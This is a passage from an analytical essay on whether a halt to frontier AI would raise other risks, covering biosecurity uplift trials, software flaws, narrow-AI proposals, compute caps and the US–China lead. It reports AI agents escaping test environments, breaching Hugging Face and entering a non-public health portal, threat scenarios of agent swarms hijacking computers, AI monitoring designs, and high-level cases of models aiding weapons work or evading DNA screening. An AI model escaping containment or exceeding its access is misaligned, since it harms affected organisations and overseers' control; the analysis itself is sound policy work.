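All these figures reflect only the defensive use of stronger AI, but it may also help people who want to cause a pandemic. Ord is concerned that as more people become able to release a catastrophic pathogen, the chance grows that one of them will want to, even though very few people do.

Experiments have measured this help in two settings and found different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little biological experience on hard problems they solved on a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

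The advantage mostly disappeared in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stood in for some of the skills an attacker would need. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without, a difference well within chance. Since only nine people completed them, the result can't rule out a moderate effect. The group with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and pooling all the tasks in one model gave an estimated success rate with AI about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

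The experiment used models from mid-2025, which are now old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a repeat could find a larger effect. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known kinds of biological weapon, though it stayed below the company's threshold for helping experts to develop new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does help, but mostly with digital tasks rather than physical ones. The biosecurity researcher Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between such tests and an estimate of real-world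 danger. An attack also requires intent, materials and freedom from detection, which none of these experiments measured.

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Most experts in the 2025 survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Before the laboratory results came out, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Judging the danger from test scores alone is therefore likely to overstate it, though people who assume that the tests will stay hard for AI are likely to respond too late.

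### When the share is negative

If stronger AI raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe, the share it removes is negative, and a halt lowers the risk by delaying the increase. The share is

s = 1 − (yearly probability with stronger AI ÷ yearly probability without it).

The table uses forecasts from both surveys, each starting from a yearly probability of 0.3 percent. The first row is a made-up case for comparison. A minus sign in the last column means that the joint halt makes an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths less likely.

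| Scenario | Yearly probability with stronger AI | Share removed | Effect of the joint halt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves the risk (illustrative) | 0.15% | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | −4 | −2.4 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make a live virus, no new safeguards | 1.25% | −3.2 | −1.9 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | −0.33 | −0.2 |
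| A repeat of the laboratory trial finds that AI raises success fivefold | 0.7% | −1.3 | −0.8 |

The second row overstates what a halt could achieve now, because existing models already pass that test and would stay in use. A halt could prevent only the further danger from stronger models. The later laboratory results suggest that experts who treated the test as the turning point may also have overrated it.

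The two rows about making a virus matter more to someone judging a halt. The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought that together these would bring the risk most of the way back to where it started. A government could adopt both without halting anything, and if they work as well as the experts expect, a halt would reduce this danger by only about 0.2 points over two years. But safeguards of this kind do little for models whose weights anyone can download. The survey also considered requiring companies to keep the weights of frontier models private.

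The two example halts can come out with opposite signs, because defenders and attackers may not lose access to stronger AI for the same length of time. Let D be the share of the yearly probability that stronger AI removes by helping defenders, and A the share that it adds by helping attackers. Then

added risk ≈ p × (D × delay for defenders − A × delay for attackers).

With illustrative values of 0.3 percent for p, 0.5 for D and 1 for A, AI helps attackers more than defenders. The joint halt delays both kinds of help by two years and lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points. Under the solo halt, American defenders might wait the full year for stronger models because they do not trust foreign ones with sensitive work, while attackers switch to a foreign model after three months. The risk would then rise by 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.25) = 0.075 points. If American defenders used foreign models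 just as readily, both delays would be short and the halt would slightly lower the risk.

### Software flaws in 2026

Both effects appear sooner in cybersecurity, because defenders can repair software without clinical trials or factories. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

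Repairs to software still lag well behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use a model with strong hacking abilities to secure their software, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 of these flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent, and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software. As with vaccines, the stage that was already fast has sped up, but the slow stage still depends on people, in this case maintainers who must check each report, write a repair and persuade users to install it.

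Attackers have so far exploited about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. This is reassuring about the typical flaw, but 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, compared with under 700 for the 2025 total. If the share is accurate, the number of flaws under attack has roughly doubled. AI did not cause all of that increase, and a count of flaws does not measure the damage. The potential for damage is growing, though. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites AI Security Institute evaluations in which advanced models broke into simulated corporate networks and gained extensive control of them.

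Under the joint halt, attackers and maintainers would both keep using existing models. Maintainers would have time to work through the backlog before attackers had anything stronger, which would help if they used it. But the flaws exist whether or not anyone finds them, so a stronger model that finds and repairs them before attackers do leaves software permanently safer, and the halt would postpone that too. Nobody has counted the attacks that this year's repairs prevented, so the sign of s for cybersecurity remains unknown, even with a hundred thousand recorded flaws.

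## Checking whether narrower AI could supply that protection

The estimates of added risk fall if some of the delayed protection arrives during the halt anyway. Several writers have suggested ways to do this, mostly by restraining work on powerful general models while developers keep building narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task. Both example halts allow narrow AI development. This is also the middle course suggested earlier for rejecting step 5 of the symmetry objection. It works only if narrow systems can provide enough of the protection without creating an unquantifiable danger of their own.

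### Five versions of the idea

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closest to the example halts. It proposes that governments cap the computation used to train any model at 10^27 operations and impose the strictest legal liability on systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level ability. Developers could keep building systems that lack one of these properties. Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little", because some of the most capable systems are narrow and small. AlphaFold, for example, took about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but argues that almost everyone who waits will still get the benefits, whereas a rush could end in disaster. However, people who die in the meantime would not get those benefits.

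Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, would rather speed up defence than slow down everything else. In *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration, he favours technologies such as wastewater monitoring, air filters, pocket virus detectors and open-source vaccines. Few of these need stronger AI. Buterin thinks that delaying technology in general is very harmful and rewards whoever cheats. But if legal liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. That would be harsher than the joint halt in one respect, because it would also take away most of the hardware that runs today's models. The remaining hardware could run a system as small as AlphaFold, but it might not support widespread use of general models.

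A third proposal involves no halt. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes very capable AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation. One service develops new services, and Drexler expects the collection to approach superintelligent performance at almost everything. Human oversight of the separate parts would make it safer than a single powerful agent, though Drexler accepts that it could still empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. The proposal is hard to combine with a halt, because AI would keep advancing if a government let the services improve freely, and banning the service that develops new ones would remove the main source of progress.

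*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting AI's agency instead of its breadth. Bengio and colleagues argue that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act, so removing any one of these prevents most of the danger. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability of an answer to any question in any field, but would have no goals. Researchers could use it to plan experiments, and companies could use it to check and block risky actions by AI agents. Their argument starts close to the rule, since they say the precautionary principle must apply when a danger is extremely severe and its likelihood unknown. They think the principle requires careful evaluation and a safer design, not a general halt.

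A halt could hinder this design. Bengio and colleagues say that a system that checks an agent must be at least as capable as that agent, so a useful Scientist AI might eventually have to be stronger than the best existing model. The evidence that it would be safe is also theoretical so far. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to give such a system hidden goals. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the system.

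Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), want people to develop selected AI applications sooner, including forecasting tools, aids for verifying treaties, systems that spot outbreaks early and screening that stops people from making dangerous viruses. Their methods include collecting specialised data and removing obstacles to adoption. They expect to gain a few weeks in some cases and years in others, and say even a small gain matters if it puts a defence ahead of the threat it is meant for. Anyone can start on this without an international agreement. But some of their methods work by having an application ready for when general AI becomes good enough to support it, which a halt would delay. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers the worry that such work speeds up AI in general, and describes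 some applications, such as negotiation tools, as peripheral to core AI progress.

### Which defences need stronger models

Specialised models already do some of the defensive work. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and whose second version dates from 2020. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model trained on the genomes of more than 100,000 species. That September, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using related models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, which might one day help to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Companies that sell synthetic DNA also use specialised software to check orders for dangerous sequences.

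The designers of the Cambridge coronavirus vaccine, which Gavi described as the first designed entirely by AI, cannot have relied on today's general models, because volunteers received the first doses in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Southampton helps trial new 'universal vaccine' technology* (University of Southampton, 2026) reports that the trial found the vaccine safe in 39 healthy volunteers. But *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics* (Lutton, 2026) reports that the immune responses were modest and that a larger phase 2 trial should follow. More than four years after the first injection, nobody knows whether the vaccine prevents disease.

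Today's general models could do much more than people have yet asked of them. In *Nature* in 2025, Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described a team of AI agents that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with high-level direction from a human researcher. The agents chose and combined several specialised protein tools to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against newer variants of the Covid virus. Two looked promising against recent variants in laboratory tests. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a halt would leave people free to connect current ones to the same kinds of tools. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. The number is speculative, but people would plausibly still be finding uses for existing models when a two-year halt ended.

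Some tasks seem to need stronger AI, such as planning and running a research programme for months with little supervision, or predicting from a vaccine's design how well it will protect people, which would let developers skip candidates that are going to fail. No model has been shown to predict protection reliably, and the modest responses in the Cambridge trial suggest that this is still hard. CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* reports researchers' hopes that machine learning will reveal failures earlier. It cites a US government estimate that bringing a new vaccine to market costs $886.8 million on average. Machine learning has already helped Lbachir BenMohamed's team at the University of California, Irvine, design a vaccine against many coronaviruses, but its first planned test in people was as a treatment for long Covid.

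This list of tasks could soon be out of date. A similar list written in early 2025 might well have included the virology troubleshooting test, which AI passed years before most experts expected.

### The case from mathematics and programming

Mathematics offers the best evidence that specialised systems are only a stopgap. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. AI then moved on to research problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its general model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace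 problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

General models are also taking over the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a post that month, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Biologists who build specialised models also write code and design training runs, so a stronger general model would probably help them. On this view, halting general AI would also hinder narrow AI, because progress on narrow AI increasingly depends on general models.

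This is a strong objection to banning general models but a weaker one to a halt, which would leave existing models in use, including those that produced this year's proofs and code. A halt would prevent the next increase, and the rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests it could be large. Some of that rise may come from better tools and from engineers learning to delegate, both of which could continue during a halt.

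It is less clear that progress would be as fast in biology. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can try many arguments and discard the ones that fail. A vaccine candidate still has to go through trials, which limited the speed of the Bundibugyo response. AlphaFold did not need new experiments because it could learn from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out in the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable collection of results on how people's immune systems respond to new vaccine designs.

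Experiments that robots can run lie somewhere in between. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost by about 40 percent. This was a real gain in biology from a general model, but each experiment was small, quick and safe to get wrong, unlike a trial in people.

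Stronger AI might help more by choosing better vaccine candidates than by working faster. Suppose that testing a candidate takes two years, one in ten succeeds, and a developer tests them one at a time. Finding a vaccine that works then takes 20 years on average. If a better model raised the success rate to one in five, the average would fall to 10 years, a far larger saving than faster design alone could achieve. Developers can test several candidates at once, so a better model would usually save less time than this, but it would still save money. It is unclear whether choosing better candidates takes a stronger general model or only a specialised one with better data. Losing this improvement is the most plausible way a halt could lead to more deaths than the record of specialised models suggests.

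### Misuse of specialised models

An exemption for narrow AI would let dangerous work through along with useful work. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues reported changing a drug-discovery model to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. The exercise shows that a specialised tool may need little change to become useful to an attacker, but not how easily an attacker could make the molecules.

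Protein models raise a similar problem for screening DNA orders. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised the genes for them. After software suppliers updated their programs, screening caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The defence improved quickly once researchers had found the gap, but the remaining 3 percent still matters when attackers can choose which variants to order.

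The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues later found that further training on such viruses could restore some of the missing ability. Because anyone can download Evo 2, its developers cannot stop people from doing this. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could use their Scientist AI to design biological weapons, and propose that a second copy should refuse requests whose probability of harm exceeds a set limit.

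Nobody can put a defensible probability on a catastrophe from these tools, so under the rule continuing with narrow AI is intolerable as well, and the middle course does not avoid step 5. It does better when the options are compared. Specialised biology models will exist whether or not general development halts, so anyone judging the halt should count against it only the extra misuse it causes, for example by moving researchers and chips from general AI into biology.

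### Writing a definition that an inspector could check

A halt that exempts narrow AI needs a definition of narrow. Aguirre's draft describes a system with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. MuZero, a DeepMind system, learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of video games without anyone giving it the rules. DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so a copy that plays only Go fits the definition. Yet Aguirre's table of risk tiers lists MuZero as strongly general, presumably because the same method can learn many games.

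MuZero also plays at expert level, so Aguirre's scheme counts it as strong in two properties, while GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality. Oddly, MuZero would therefore face stricter rules than GPT-4, including registration before training and independent audits before release. The definition can also understate a system's danger. An expert virology model could be entirely narrow, and Aguirre suggests in a footnote that it should go into a higher tier anyway.

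Phrases such as "limited scope" also leave inspectors arguing with developers about what the developers intended. Computation is easier to measure, so Aguirre adds a cap on it. A cap of 10^27 operations is about 50 times what outside estimates say GPT-4's training used (about 2 × 10^25), and about 5 million times what AlphaFold needed. Governments could set the cap far lower without affecting models of AlphaFold's size. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, as Aguirre acknowledges. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach the same performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that held for general models, a cap would allow the equivalent of about six times as much training by the end of the joint halt.

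Developers can also make a small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one. Aguirre counts the larger model's training compute towards the small model's total. This closes a loophole but creates another misclassification, because a vaccine-design model that learned from a frontier model above the cap would also exceed the cap, even if it could run on a laptop.

The danger from biology models calls for a much lower limit on training compute than for general models, but defensive biology models would exceed it too. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeds the lower threshold. That threshold is reasonable for reporting, since it helps a government identify which models to examine, but a ban at the same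 level would stop some of the work that is supposed to replace stronger general models.

An inspector could also test a model's breadth by giving it tasks outside its declared purpose. A copy of MuZero trained on Go would fail them and correctly count as narrow. A system for driving cars might do better than expected, because reliable driving takes a lot of general knowledge. Drexler's proposal raises a harder problem. If an inspector approves a thousand narrow services one at a time, and software then links them, the result may be a general system that nobody has inspected. A workable definition would have to cover the combined system as well as its parts, and would need a separate list of dangerous subjects on which even a narrow model must be licensed.

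### How much of the protection would still arrive

The delayed-protection formula can take account of all this with one more term. Let r be the share of the delayed protection that specialised and existing models would supply on time. The added risk is then roughly

p × s × d × (1 − r).

If r is zero, the joint halt adds about 0.007 percentage points of risk, using Ord's probability for an engineered pandemic and assuming stronger AI would remove one tenth of that risk. None of the five proposals includes a value for r, so the values below are illustrative readings of what each one implies for a two-year halt.

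| View | What it assumes | r | Added risk from the joint halt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Narrow tools and existing models do nearly all the work | 0.9 | 0.0007 |
| Buterin | Filters, tests and monitoring matter most, though a cut in computing power slows the rest | 0.8 | 0.0014 |
| Drexler, services keep improving | The halt does not cover AI that builds new services | 0.9 | 0.0007 |
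| Drexler, new services restricted | Only services that already exist contribute | 0.5 | 0.0034 |
| Bengio and colleagues | The halt exempts Scientist AI, which arrives partway through | 0.6 | 0.0027 |
| Forethought | Tools that existing models support arrive on time and the others wait | 0.5 | 0.0034 |
| Critics who think general models drive all progress | Only work already under way arrives on time | 0.2 | 0.0054 |

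For pandemics, a value of one half or more is easier to defend than the critics' figure, because specialised models already do much of the design work and the slowest stages do not depend on AI. The value would be lower for a ten-year halt, since people would gradually run out of new uses for existing models, and lower for cybersecurity, where general models find most of the new flaws. The added risk varies by a factor of eight across the values in the table. Forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic differ by far more, so a better estimate of that probability would reduce the uncertainty about this risk more than a better estimate of what narrow AI can do.

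## Estimating the risk of losing the lead to less careful developers

On the more defensible assumptions, delaying pandemic defences adds only a few thousandths of a percentage point to the risk of existential catastrophe. Most critics of a halt worry more that a less careful developer would use the time to overtake the current leaders and train the dangerous model itself. That claim combines several predictions that an analyst can estimate one at a time.

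### The catch-up calculation

For the solo halt, the added risk is roughly

added risk ≈ q × g,

where q is the extra chance that a foreign rival overtakes American developers because of the halt, and g is the extra danger if it does. To find g, take the probability of catastrophe when the rival builds the first dangerously capable model and subtract the probability when the present leader builds it. Suppose that the halt gives a rival an extra 30 percent chance of overtaking, and that the danger is 15 percent with the rival in front and 10 percent with an American company in front. The halt then adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points.

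These figures are all invented, but the added risk from losing the lead comes out at about 440 times the risk the solo halt adds by delaying pandemic defences, so critics are right to concentrate on the lead. The estimate leaves out whatever the world gains when American developers train nothing stronger for a year, so it is not the net effect of the halt.

The chance q depends on the American lead L and the length of the halt T, both in months, and on the rival's pace v during the halt, as a share of the pace at which American models were improving before it. The rival overtakes if v × T is greater than L. The table gives the pace the rival would need.

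| American lead | One-month halt | Three-month halt | One-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 400% | 133% | 33% |
| 6 months | 600% | 200% | 50% |
| 8 months | 800% | 267% | 67% |
| 18 months | 1,800% | 600% | 150% |

With a six-month lead, the solo halt keeps American developers in front only if the rival's pace drops below half. Setting q at 30 percent means judging that the rival's pace has a 30 percent chance of staying above half. A one-month halt is safe in every row, and a post in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, makes this point.

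### How long the lead is

The best public estimate comes from a commenter in the same thread, who compared scores on an index of model capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, reached a score that an American model had first passed on 23 April, which puts the lead at six months. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". A range of four to eight months is consistent with both. An index of released models can mislead in either direction, since American companies hold back some of their strongest systems and a model can match another's test scores without being as useful.

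The lead in computing power is longer. Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 10 percent of the computing power but 18 percent of the chips, because its chips are weaker on average. Epoch AI used customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. These records could miss chips that are smuggled later.

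In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is in computing power, where he uses a ratio of nine to one. He thinks its lead of a few months in research matters much less. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's capacity grew at that rate, it would take about 22 months to reach the present American level.

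Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others, so he estimates that the American company moves about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models. A Chinese company working alone would therefore move at 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53 percent of the American pace, and would make 6.3 months' worth of American progress during a one-year halt. If the American lead were six months at the start, the two would be almost exactly tied at the end. With a four-month lead, the Chinese company would finish about two months ahead, and with an eight-month lead, it would still be nearly two months behind.

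A one-year solo halt is therefore close to the break-even point, and small errors in the inputs change the answer. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its companies' computing power while American companies cannot. If pooling gave one Chinese project as much as a leading American company has, that project would progress at about the American company's normal pace and be six months ahead by the end of the halt. American developers would still have their chips, however. If they then moved 1.9 times as fast as the rival, they would close the six-month gap in about seven months, though it could take longer because the rival's better models would speed up its own research.

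Parrack's argument concerns pacing, his term for running AI research below full speed while continuing to sell AI. It supports a halt less well, because a company that slows down can choose to stay just ahead of its rivals, which it couldn't do if it stopped training. His conclusion also assumes that export controls hold and that nobody steals the models. He accepts that without better security the American lead is close to illusory, since a state that copied a model's weights could close much of the gap overnight.

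### What a rival could do with nobody to copy

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down, rather than its size today. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, built with domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

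The division matters because a halt affects the two parts differently. The best existing American models stay in use during a halt, so rivals can keep distilling them until they catch up. To get ahead of those models, rivals would need their own research, because they cannot distil a model that nobody has trained.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. If the US official is right,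 v would fall sharply once a rival drew level, and the solo halt would be much safer than the break-even figure suggests.

In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also blames distillation and the evasion of export controls for keeping Chinese companies close behind, and argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable. In the table, an 18-month lead makes a one-year halt safe even if rivals continue at full pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, so its claims should be checked against evidence from other sources.

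### Whether rivals would slow down as well

Public statements from China suggest that the country would not stop just because American companies did. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei said that same month that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks that American developers report and should build faster.

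Chinese advisers repeated the point on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and compared AI to civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety requirements.

These remarks are evidence that v would stay high, but weaker evidence of how careful a Chinese leader would be. Gao wanted restrictions on systems that can exceed their design parameters or change their own objectives, which are similar to those American advocates of a slowdown fear. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they set. Advisers also do not decide policy, and officials who expect a negotiation have a reason to sound unwilling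 beforehand.

### How much more careful the leader is

There is less evidence for the other factor, g, than for q. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, and how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

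American companies' record in 2026 does not suggest that they are especially careful. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, breached Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. No comparable list exists for Chinese companies, but that may reflect weaker models or less disclosure as much as greater care.

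Xu's remark suggests a reason g could be positive even if Chinese developers are just as conscientious. A company that has never seen its models misbehave in these ways would first encounter the problem at the frontier, unless American companies had published what they learned. Publishing safety research during a halt would then reduce g, so it would be an easy addition to the solo halt.

Some people who cite this danger are worried instead that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI might dominate other countries, even if no one loses control of the AI. That harm needs a separate estimate. If g covers only loss of control, it could plausibly be zero or negative, in which case the solo halt adds no risk of this kind.

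### The slowdown debate of 2026

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, changed his position over three essays he wrote during the year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that stopping was untenable because other companies would build the technology nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. He asked governments to intervene as surgically as possible until there was stronger evidence of concrete danger.

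By September Amodei thought there was such evidence, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

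*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. It describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which none wants to slow down alone. Others saw the same problem between countries. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against a slowdown. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replied that people who fear China's AI misjudge Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States.

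In the third essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, as an experiment. Faisal reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

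The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gets an even smaller figure from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI scenarios. In that model, the 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the six-week training delay gains two or three days.

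A delay of 84 days would use up only part of American developers' lead of four to eight months. The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait alone. On Häggström's assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the lead. In Lifland's model, the waits delay the automation of research by only two months and that of most office work by up to five, presumably because other work continues during each wait. If that is closer to the truth, one company or country could manage the longer wait alone too.

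Häggström goes further, concluding that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. This principle is hard to reject, but whether Anthropic would delay the outcome by stopping depends on how quickly others would reach the same point, so we still need to estimate v.

### Stopping alone, with conditions

In the autumn, *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, started a related argument over whether a single company should stop. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, as he restates in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of careful companies racing ahead and using their lead for safety.

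Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback amounts to the same plan as open nationalism, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". In the terms used here, the fallback assumes a large positive g, and everyone in a race has a motive to make that assumption in their own favor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the people who keep building.

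Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) gives a more useful reply for judging a solo halt. Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends a pause that a company ends if nobody else follows, with its staff moving to safety work and products in the meantime. If the company resumes after three months, a rival six months behind would have to move at twice the American pace to overtake it in that time. The condition removes most of the risk of losing the lead and lets the company test whether rivals respond. Irving concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies seldom do. The solo halt has no such condition, so a government could make it safer by adding one.

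Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an agreement. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a unilateral pause could help start negotiations but would not be enough without an agreement.

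### Why the joint halt scores differently

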